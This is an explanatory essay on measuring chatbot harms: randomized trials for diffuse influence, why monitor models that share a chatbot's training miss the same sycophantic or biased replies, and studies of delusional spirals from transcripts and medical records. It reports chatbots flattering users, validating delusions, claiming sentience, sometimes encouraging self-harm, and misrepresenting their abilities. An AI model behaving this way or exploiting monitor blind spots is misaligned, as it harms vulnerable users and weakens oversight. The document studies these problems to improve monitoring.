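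The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may try similar methods for biology or cybersecurity, but has announced no plan to use them for gradual changes in belief. The restriction makes sense for privacy. A note about a possible suicide plan can be short and expire soon, and experts broadly agree on how ChatGPT should respond. To notice that Ruth was seeing less of her family, ChatGPT would have to keep notes on her ordinary life for a year. OpenAI says the notes are not meant to be that kind of long-term memory.

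Even a complete history wouldn't show what caused the change. Ruth may have asked about more invitations because she was already avoiding her family. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) criticises the trial by OpenAI and MIT on similar grounds. Every participant used ChatGPT, so changes in their loneliness during the trial may have reflected trends in the whole population. Separating ChatGPT's effect from those trends requires a comparison group.

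### Random assignment

The most convincing way to measure diffuse influence is to assign people to different models at random and compare what they do. Suppose 50% of people who ask about a family invitation decline it when they use the old model, and the company wants to know whether a new model raises that to 51%. The number of people it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

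Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.51. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would show a difference one time in 20 if the models had the same effect. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real shift of this size four times in five. The first part comes to about 7.85, the bracket to 0.4999 and the denominator to 0.0001. That makes n about 39,200, so the company needs roughly 40,000 people per group.

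The required number rises steeply as the shift gets smaller:

| Share who decline, old model and new model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |
| 50% and 50.1% | 3.9 million |

A university team could manage the first two rows but would struggle with the third. A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage all four if it knew what each person had decided.

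That is the main difficulty, because the log doesn't record whether Ruth went to dinner. The company would have to ask her. If one person in ten answered, it would need to send the survey to about 400,000 people per group, and those who replied might not be typical. It would also have to find people with an invitation to consider. If it surveyed everyone and 5% had asked the model about one, a shift of one percentage point among that 5% would be 0.05 points in the whole group, and detecting it would take about 16 million people per group. The company could instead select people who had asked about family invitations before the experiment began, but then it would need a record of who they were.

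With random assignment, neither people nor software need to read any conversations. Publishing the result safely is also easy, because differential privacy with ε = 1 would typically change each group's count by one or two people, while chance alone would change it by about 100. Collecting the data is the sensitive part, because the company has to connect an account to a decision in someone's private life. The company should also get people's consent, as Phang and colleagues argue for experiments on emotional wellbeing.

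Some choices, such as signing a petition, are easier to record than others. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used petitions and found sizeable effects on both people's actions and their attitudes. Earlier work in other fields found that attitudes and actions don't always change together.

As with staged releases, comparing versions misses any influence that they share. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how six models from six companies affected people's views. If they had compared the models only with one another, they might have concluded that the models had no influence. They found the effect by comparing people who used the models to discuss the subject with the group that talked about travel. To measure its chatbot's total influence, a company therefore needs some people who don't use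 it for the subject in question, and it can't easily arrange that among its own customers.

Finding an effect doesn't show that it is harmful. Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens receive balanced information, question experts and discuss an issue before giving their opinion again. Conversations with the models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, which the researchers take as a sign that the influence was broadly good. But the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the conversations did not. There is no such standard for family dinners. Declining more invitations will make some people lonelier and help others get away from relatives who treat them badly.

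### Chatbot words in human speech

The clearest evidence of diffuse influence outside a laboratory comes from researchers who had no chat logs. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, looked for those words in 824,634 podcast episodes. They had screened the episodes for unscripted speech so that speakers couldn't be reading out text ChatGPT had written.

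They estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT with a method called synthetic control. For "delve", they found a combination of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used it to predict how often people would have said "delve" afterwards. In science and technology podcasts, people said "delve" about 44% more than predicted between 13 and 18 months after the release, with an uncertainty range of 22% to 63%.

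An experiment with 496 people showed how a chatbot could influence people's word choice. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

No classifier would flag a reply for containing "delve", so this is a real example of an effect on many people that single conversations could not reveal. It was unusually easy to detect because, for about 18 months, most people who used a chatbot used the same model, which used certain distinctive, easily counted words unusually often. The effect on "delve" was much weaker in a general sample of podcasts, at about 9%, and in sports podcasts the word became slightly less common than predicted. A change in how people weigh their careers against their families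 would have no such marker, and many other things could cause it.

The effect on "delve" later reversed. By the end of the study, people were using the word less than predicted, perhaps because it had become known as a sign of AI writing. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.

### From 2025 to more capable AI

The delusions of 2025 were extreme and visible in the text, and users and their families reported them, but they still took months to recognise. A slight push on ordinary choices should take longer to recognise, because it leaves fainter signs and gives people little to complain about. If later, more capable models also have more influence, they could do more harm before anyone notices.

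The premises about 2025 are well supported, but they support the conclusion about subtler influence less than they seem to. OpenAI was slow mainly because nobody ran its existing classifiers on live traffic and acted on the results. The delay therefore suggests inattention more than difficulty in detecting delusions, and a company that pays attention could be much faster next time. The argument is stronger if it is based on complaints. OpenAI withdrew its flattering April update within days because users mocked it publicly, but people who don't know that a chatbot has influenced them can't complain about it.

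The vocabulary study appeared in September 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, whereas outsiders waited about six months for the first estimate of delusions. The difference in speed fits the argument, but it is only one case, and the researchers were not trying to provide an early warning.

There is reasonable evidence that more capable models have more influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. How companies refined their models after that initial training mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, and a smaller share of its factual claims was accurate. The two versions were about the same size and had the same name, so users had little reason to expect a difference.

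The researchers had told all of these models to persuade people. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that training a model on examples of persuasion about harmless topics made it more likely to persuade people about controversial and harmful ones, even without being asked. We don't know whether commercial training has this effect. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot outside an experiment. But people already ask chatbots for personal advice, so chatbots could influence the private decisions of people who have no interest in politics.

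Anthropic and OpenAI now run far more automated checks than they did in early 2025, which should shorten the delay in detecting delusions and other harms with visible signs. But most of the published checks still judge one reply or conversation at a time, and the notes OpenAI keeps across conversations don't cover gradual influence.

A large company can also easily compare whole sets of its model's answers every week, and could catch a change in the model's advice before much harm was done. But reading answers, however many, can't show what users would have decided without the model.

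The last reply is that people now know to look for this influence. That may help users, but the evidence conflicts. Warnings did not help people using biased writing assistants, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief general warning gave people some protection against a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. An argument from a chatbot may be easier to resist than a suggestion that appears in the middle of one's own sentence.

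Researchers know to look for this kind of influence, as the number of experiments published in 2026 shows, but they still have to decide what to measure. A company that assigned 80,000 people to two models would detect an effect on family dinners only if it had suspected one beforehand and asked participants about it.

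## When the monitoring model shares the faults of the model it watches

When Anthropic uses Clio to study Claude's conversations, another version of Claude reads them. Suppose Ruth complains that her sister is selfish for expecting her at dinner, and Claude warmly agrees. If training has taught Claude to treat such agreement as kindness, a monitor with similar training may record the reply as kind. The same fault would then both produce the flattering reply and keep it out of the count of sycophantic replies. A slanted political answer could also go undetected if both models treat the slant as neutral.

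Two models can share a mistake for several reasons. They may lack the same knowledge. If neither has learned that two medicines interact dangerously, the monitor model can't detect that the chatbot failed to warn about the interaction. They may also have learned similar values, because a company tends to train its models on similar standards for a good reply. Finally, the monitor model may rate writing that resembles its own more highly, and so approve a bad reply written in a similar style.

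### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 harmful replies, corrects 900 and sends the other 100 because it misjudges them. A monitor model that read all 1,000 drafts would also misjudge 100. If their mistakes were independent, both models would misjudge about 10 of the 1,000 drafts, or 1%.

If the mistakes are correlated, the overlap is larger. Let p be the chance that the chatbot misjudges a harmful reply and q the chance that the monitor model does. The correlation between two yes-or-no events, written φ (phi), is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the chance that both events happen minus the chance we would expect if they were independent, which is p × q. The standard deviation of an event with probability p is √[p(1 − p)]. So

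φ = [P(both) − pq] ÷ √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

and rearranging gives

P(both) = pq + φ × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

When p and q are both 0.1, the square root is 0.09. With a correlation of 0.6, P(both) is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. Both models misjudge the same 64 of the 1,000 drafts, instead of the same 10.

The 6.4% figure understates the effect on monitoring, because users see only the 100 replies that the chatbot misjudged, and the monitor model misses 64 of them. Its recall is 90% on harmful drafts in general but only 36% on the harmful replies that the chatbot sends. A company that tests its monitor model on a general collection of harmful replies could therefore measure 90% recall and not discover the lower figure.

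### How often models are wrong together

A correlation of 0.6 is high but plausible. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. At a correlation of 0.39, the monitor model in the example would miss 45 of the 100 harmful replies. The correlation could be higher or lower for judging flattery, which is a different task.

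The best evidence on shared gaps in knowledge comes from multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so most of the overlap would remain if a company used another company's model as its monitor.

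Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges to grade other models' answers. Each judge tended to overestimate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The overestimates were often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this more directly. Their measure of similarity builds on an older one called error consistency:

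k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. In the example with 1,000 drafts, the models agree on 92.8%, and independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 82%, so k is also 0.6. The newer measure, CAPA, also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although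 the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

In both studies, more capable models also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. These models are all at least a year and a half old, and newer ones get far fewer such questions wrong. But if the trend has continued, a monitoring model is more likely to share whatever mistakes the chatbot still makes.

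### A preference for familiar writing

Clio mostly classifies conversations by prompting a model to judge whether they fit a written description. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied a similar format, in which a judge model decides whether a reply meets one written criterion at a time. Even on criteria that a program could check, such as using no commas, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failing reply if they had written it themselves.

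In a test on medical conversations, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 1.5 times as often as those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such bias. Judges favoured their own responses more on criteria about communication and when to send someone for emergency care, which also matter in conversations with people in distress. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so they used the majority vote of five models. A failure that most of the five missed would not have been counted.

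The preference extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families judged pairs of replies that they had not written. Each family's replies got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Familiar wording seems to be part of the reason, because the effect shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for how predictable each judge found the text.

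Other researchers think that much of this literature exaggerates self-preference. A judge that compares its own wrong answer with a better one may choose its own because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checking whether the judge still chose it. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

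A monitoring model that passes a bad reply has missed the problem, whether it favoured its own text or couldn't tell that the reply was bad. The cause matters more when a company chooses a remedy. Using a judge from another developer removes the favouritism, but that judge may find the same questions just as hard.

All models also seem to share some tastes. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between product descriptions written by a person and by a model. Each of the five chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models' extra preference for their own writing was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. A 5-point preference would almost certainly have been detected. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, but if newer ones are similar,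 a monitoring model from another company would have the same taste for model-written text.

The most relevant test for sycophancy comes from *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged whether replies were sycophantic. When a judge came from the same family as the model it was grading, its odds of calling an answer sycophantic changed by only 4%, which was barely significant. For sycophancy in the models' reasoning, the change was 2% and not significant. Favouritism within a family is therefore probably a small problem here. But the test only compares the judges with each other, so it can't detect flattery that all three overlook.

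### Values learned in training

Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a reply. If the preference model gives high scores to flattery, every model it helps to train may learn to favor flattery, including one that later works as a monitor.

Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models in their study of disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 first wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for instance by ending with a doubtful claim for Claude to confirm. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus marked the disempowering ones.

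The preference model then selected the reply it scored highest from groups of these replies. Larger groups give the model's scoring more influence over which reply wins, so if it tended to score disempowering replies lower, they should have won less often as the groups grew. Their share of the wins barely changed. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, yet it sometimes chose a disempowering reply when a better one was available.

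The result suggests indifference to disempowerment more than a preference for it, and the conversations were deliberately extreme. But indifference is enough to cause the problem. If neither a chatbot nor the model monitoring it has learned to treat a confident verdict on someone's marriage as a fault, the monitor probably won't report one unless someone specifically asks about it.

### Detecting a fault when asked

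In that experiment, Opus had instructions to look for disempowerment, and it flagged replies that the preference model had let through. A monitor model may therefore detect faults that related models commit. There is good reason to expect this, because a monitor only has to compare a finished conversation with a definition, and the user is not trying to persuade it. A chatbot has to answer the question, please the user and avoid flattery all at once, often while the user argues back. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back.

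There is a fair amount of evidence that a developer's models can flag problems in conversations with its own chatbot. OpenAI's own classifiers flagged most of ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks when Steven Adler ran them. Opus rated more than a thousand conversations with Claude as severe for reality distortion potential. Anthropic even warns that Claude's cluster descriptions tend to give the worst interpretation.

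*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested whether Claude can recognise parasocial relationships, which are one-sided emotional attachments. Claude wrote 30 conversations between a user and a chatbot: ten with a parasocial relationship, ten in which the chatbot was merely sycophantic, and ten with neither. Claude Opus 4.1 then read each conversation one message at a time and judged it five times after every message. The results depended on how many of the five judgements had to agree:

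| Judgements needed to flag a conversation | Parasocial | Sycophantic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With the strictest rule, Claude made no mistakes and usually flagged the parasocial conversations within the first three messages. But a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations would still have a 12% chance of flagging none in a sample of 20, and that error rate would make it useless for finding anything rare. More importantly, Claude also wrote the conversations it judged. They contain the signs that Claude associates with attachment, so any sign it doesn't recognise would be missing from both the test and the results.

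A monitor model that flags replies more readily misses fewer of the harmful replies that the chatbot also misjudges, but it raises more false alarms. Suppose it misses only 2% of harmful replies in general, while the chatbot still misjudges 10% and the correlation stays at 0.39. By the formula, it would miss about 18 of the 100 harmful replies the chatbot sends, compared with 45 for a monitor model that misses 10% in general.

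Asking directly helps much less when the models lack the relevant knowledge. In *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), three small models from different developers had only to decide whether factual claims were true. The researchers had made some of the claims false by changing a number or a name. The models tended to miss the same errors, with correlations of 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. All three accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, 3 times as often for numbers and 18 times as often for names. When the researchers supplied a reliable reference text with each claim, the three models never all accepted the same false claim.

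A monitor model can probably recognise flattery if the company defines it well, and can check medical facts if it has a trustworthy source. Political slant is harder to detect because definitions of bias usually require comparing an answer with a neutral one, and the model's idea of neutral may be wrong.

### When a shared bias drops out of a trend

A monitor model with poor recall can still track changes, provided that its recall stays the same. The table follows the sycophantic replies in every 1,000 replies, and ignores false alarms:

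| Chatbot and monitor model | Sycophantic replies | Share detected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot, old monitor | 50 | 36% | 18 |
| New chatbot, old monitor | 100 | 36% | 36 |
| New chatbot, new monitor | 100 | 18% | 18 |

The reported number is far too low in both of the first two rows, but it correctly doubles between them. In the last row, the company has replaced both models. The new monitor shares more of the new chatbot's faults and has half the recall, and the report shows no change.

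Companies may upgrade the chatbot and the monitoring model together because a newer model usually reads conversations better. They can keep measurements comparable over time by running the old monitoring model unchanged alongside the new one for a while, on conversations with both the old and new chatbots. If the old monitor's results show that a problem has doubled and the new monitor's results show no change, the company should find out why before retiring the old monitor.

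A frozen monitor model gives a reliable trend only if the chatbot's faults stay equally easy to detect, and training can change that. Suppose the company uses the monitor model's verdicts to train sycophancy out of the old chatbot. If the training removes exactly the 18 replies the monitor model detects, the reported number falls to zero while 32 sycophantic replies remain. Pombal and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which models improve by their own standards without getting better at the task. To avoid this, the company needs at least one monitor model whose verdicts it never uses for training.

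### Judges from other developers

An obvious remedy for shared faults is to use a monitor model from a different company. Anthropic tried a check of this sort in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same political topic from opposing sides, such as requests to argue for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. On a sample of the pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's grades 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed 94%.

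As with OpenAI's clinicians, chance could explain much of this agreement, so it is weaker support for Sonnet's grades than it seems. Two graders who each approved 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. The six models' overall scores show the difference between developers more clearly. Sonnet's scores for even-handedness had a correlation above 0.99 with those from Opus, which is from the same developer, and 0.86 with those from GPT-5.

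In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic points out that the models were more consistent than people, even when the models came from different companies. Consistency is useful in a measuring instrument, but shared bias would also produce it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues more generally that agreement between a judge and a related model is not independent verification.

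Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that staff examined some of the disagreements between Claude and GPT-5 by hand. They found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one side had received a noticeably more persuasive answer, while Claude failed those pairs. In these cases, replacing Claude with GPT-5 as the judge would have made the test worse at finding an imbalance that could influence readers. It is better to use both models and have people read the cases where they disagree.

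Adding still more judges achieves little. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost always have been right.

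Sending private chats to a competitor would also be a serious privacy problem. A company can avoid this by running another developer's open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. In the earlier example, lowering the correlation from 0.6 to 0.39 would cut the missed replies from 64 in 100 to 45. That is a useful improvement, but people would still need to catch the many replies the model missed.

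### Human labels and planted cases

To find what every model misses, people have to read conversations that no model flagged. This is impractical for signs as rare as those of psychosis, but much easier for common faults. If 50 replies in 1,000 are sycophantic and the monitoring model flags 18 of them, about 3% of the unflagged replies are sycophantic. Someone who read 1,000 unflagged replies would find about 33 sycophantic ones, enough to show that the true rate was far above the reported one.

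Researchers have begun to compare models that judge sycophancy with people, though on a small scale. In *PersistBench* (2026), a judge had a precision of 83% and a recall of 81% on 50 human-labelled examples. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), six people reviewed a judge's scores and reasons, and on average they agreed with 85% of its sycophancy verdicts. People may accept a plausible explanation too easily, so reviewers should label a reply before they see the monitor model's verdict and reasons.

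Users should not be the reviewers either. They rated conversations with disempowerment potential above average, so asking Ruth whether Claude flattered her might repeat the mistake. Privacy rules limit Anthropic's reviewers to conversations that users have donated or, as in the disempowerment study, rated, and neither group is typical.

Planted cases avoid the privacy problem. Staff write conversations with a known fault, mix them with harmless ones and count how many of the faulty ones the monitor model detects. The altered claims in Zhou and Lin's experiment are an example, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each one. For sycophancy, staff could write a business plan with a fatal flaw and a reply that praises it. Even 50 planted cases would be enough to tell 90% recall from 36%, since the monitor model would detect about 45 at the higher rate and 18 at the lower.

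The choice of cases matters more than their number. If Claude writes them, they will mostly contain faults that Claude already recognises, as in the parasocial test. If staff collect obvious examples, those examples will measure the monitor model's recall on harmful replies in general, which can be high even when the monitor misses most of the chatbot's mistakes. The best cases are the chatbot's own replies that people later found harmful, such as those in Brooks's transcript. Companies will have to keep collecting them with users' permission, because each new chatbot may make mistakes that the old cases don't contain.

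## Checks from outside the company

Even a monitor model that recognised every fault in Claude's replies would be reading only text. Suppose Ruth writes that she has told her sister never to call again, and then stops using Claude. The log doesn't show what happened between the sisters afterwards, or whether Claude contributed to the quarrel.

It is hard to establish that a chatbot caused harm, even when the transcript looks damning. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) sets out two accounts of conversations like Allan Brooks's. In one, the user offers a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced, and the cycle repeats. In the other, the chatbot has little or no effect, and the delusion would have grown much the same whatever the chatbot said. A transcript full of agreement is consistent with either account. It is also unclear how much better replies would have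 helped, because contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. Statistical models fitted to the messages can estimate how strongly each side's delusional remarks predict the other's, but they can't show what the same person would have believed without a chatbot.

Researchers outside the companies have tried to fill these gaps with donated transcripts, medical records and experiments.

### Transcripts from people who were harmed

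In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had. The Stanford-led team found some of them through a survey it ran between September 2025 and January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, a support group for people in this position. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

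The researchers could read these conversations, which company staff normally can't do, and find out what had happened to the people who wrote them. Journalists had already confirmed some of the events, and separate interviews with many of the participants matched the logs. One participant had died by suicide. Others had spent weeks in a delusion that seriously damaged their relationships and careers.

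After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 53 codes, each describing something a message might contain. They refined these to 28, including one for users who say they feel alone and one for chatbots that claim to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. For most codes a score of 7 counted as a match, but codes about suicide and violence required a 9.

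By this method, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whichever side had sent it. Romance may have kept people talking, or long conversations may have been more likely to turn romantic.

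In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 10%. The paper reports in two places that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases, but in another it gives the figure as 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since one chart gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

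Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicide flags (85%) but only 82 of the 133 violence flags (62%). If users wrote about half of all the messages, the 51 false alarms about violence amount to one in every 3,800 user messages. Even at that low rate, false alarms made up more than a third of the violence flags. Ordinary conversations may set off fewer false alarms than these unusually dark ones did, but someone would have to read some of them to find out.

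For each code, the team also compared the model's verdicts with human ones on ten flagged messages and ten random ones. Agreement averaged 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.61 that the human raters reached among themselves on a similar scale. The model did much worse on some codes. Agreement was only 0.08, for example, on the code for chatbots that misrepresent their abilities, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks that it had flagged his conversation for review. Ten random messages are also far too few to show how many cases of a rare code the model missed.

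These percentages describe 19 people and can't be extended to chatbot users in general. The team excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, so it had no ordinary users to compare with, and chatbots may also tell people with sound business plans that their ideas are historic. Moore and colleagues warn against using the codes to decide whether someone is deluded. Their sample also leaves out anyone who still believes what the chatbot told them, since such a person has no reason to report harm. The founder of the Human Line Project told Futurism's *Crunching Numbers* that the group had received 350 cases, but that figure includes only people who knew that something had gone wrong and where to report it.

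### Cases in medical records

Doctors also treat people who would never donate a transcript. For the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched clinical notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, then read the notes to see what part AI had played. Of the 73 patients who remained, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

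Among the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the ordinary users and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. With so few patients, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

Most of the people in this result had a psychiatric history, so it does not show that chatbots commonly make healthy people mentally ill. Of the 28, 25 had already taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. A first psychotic episode can come after years of other mental illness. The researchers judged that a chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

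The timing of the cases is only suggestive. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model later known for its sycophancy. If cases had been spread evenly over the study, about 16 would have fallen in that period. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors may have asked about chatbot use more often after the press coverage of 2025. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

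Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. They used a broader definition of harm than the Vanderbilt team. Delusions were the largest category, with 11 patients, but the 38 also include people with eating disorders who used a chatbot to restrict their calories. The notes described another 32 patients whose chatbot use may have helped them, for example with loneliness, which a classifier built to detect harm would not count.

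Both studies could find a case only if a clinician had learned about the patient's chatbot use and recorded it. Søren Østergaard, who led the Danish work, calls the 38 patients the tip of the iceberg. He also thinks such notes have increased partly because staff are more aware of the issue. If twice as many doctors start asking about chatbots, recorded cases could double even if no more patients fall ill. A change in a classifier's recall can distort counts in the same way. Bergson and colleagues recommend asking about AI use routinely, which would also make the records a much steadier baseline.

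Medical records also reveal harm slowly. The notes in the Vanderbilt study ended in April 2026, but the study didn't appear until October. A patient also has to become ill enough to see a doctor before there is anything to record.

### The OpenAI-MIT trial

Researchers can't determine from transcripts or medical records what would otherwise have happened. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomized trial, though everyone in it used ChatGPT. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to type, talk with a neutral voice or talk with a more engaging one. They also randomly assigned them personal topics (such as a treasured memory), practical topics (such as budgeting) or no set topic. Of those recruited, 981 completed the study, about 109 in each of the nine groups.

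In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. They found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of their assigned condition.

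In an earlier analysis, Phang and colleagues had instead reported that people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, after controlling for how long each person had used ChatGPT. Controlling for usage can undo the benefit of random assignment. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, the people with equal usage in each group are no longer alike. The revised result is therefore safer to rely on.

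The trial does not prove that the conditions had no effect, because with about 327 people in each of the three modes, it would probably have missed any difference smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation. It also provides almost no evidence about delusions. It required only 140 minutes of use over four weeks, whereas Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks. And at the rate OpenAI estimated for its weekly users, fewer than one of the 981 participants would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

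The finding about heavy users could mean that using ChatGPT a lot makes people lonelier, or that people who are becoming lonelier use it more. We also don't know how the 1,558 people who didn't complete the trial would have scored. If people who felt worse were more likely to drop out, the trial understates the harm.

Further work on the same data suggests that the four questionnaires missed an effect. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support from the chatbot shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen that support. More than 40% of conversations in the personal-topics groups were about emotional support, far more than in the other groups. The assignment clearly changed what people talked about but made no measurable difference to their loneliness.

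*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* includes the missing comparison group, a control group that played word games. Participants did daily ten-minute sessions for three weeks, and the researchers found that chatbot use had no significant effects on loneliness or social health. After one week and again after two, chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially than the control group did. These results are mildly reassuring about light use, but they shouldn't be extended to someone who talks to a chatbot all night.

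### Why the figures do not convert into one another

Several of these studies produce a small percentage that looks as if it should be comparable with the companies' own.

| Source | What the figure counts | Out of | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October 2025 estimate | People with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly ChatGPT users | One week | 0.07% |
| Anthropic's disempowerment study | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude conversations | One week | 0.076% |
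| Moore and colleagues | Messages showing delusional thinking | Messages from users who reported harm | Each person's whole log | 15.5% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen | Patients in mental health care | About 40 months | 0.013% |
| Danish records | Patients whose mental health chatbot use seemed to harm | Psychiatric patients | About 33 months | 0.07% |

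The Danish figure equals OpenAI's by coincidence. It is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years and includes eating disorders, while OpenAI's is a share of all ChatGPT users in a single week.

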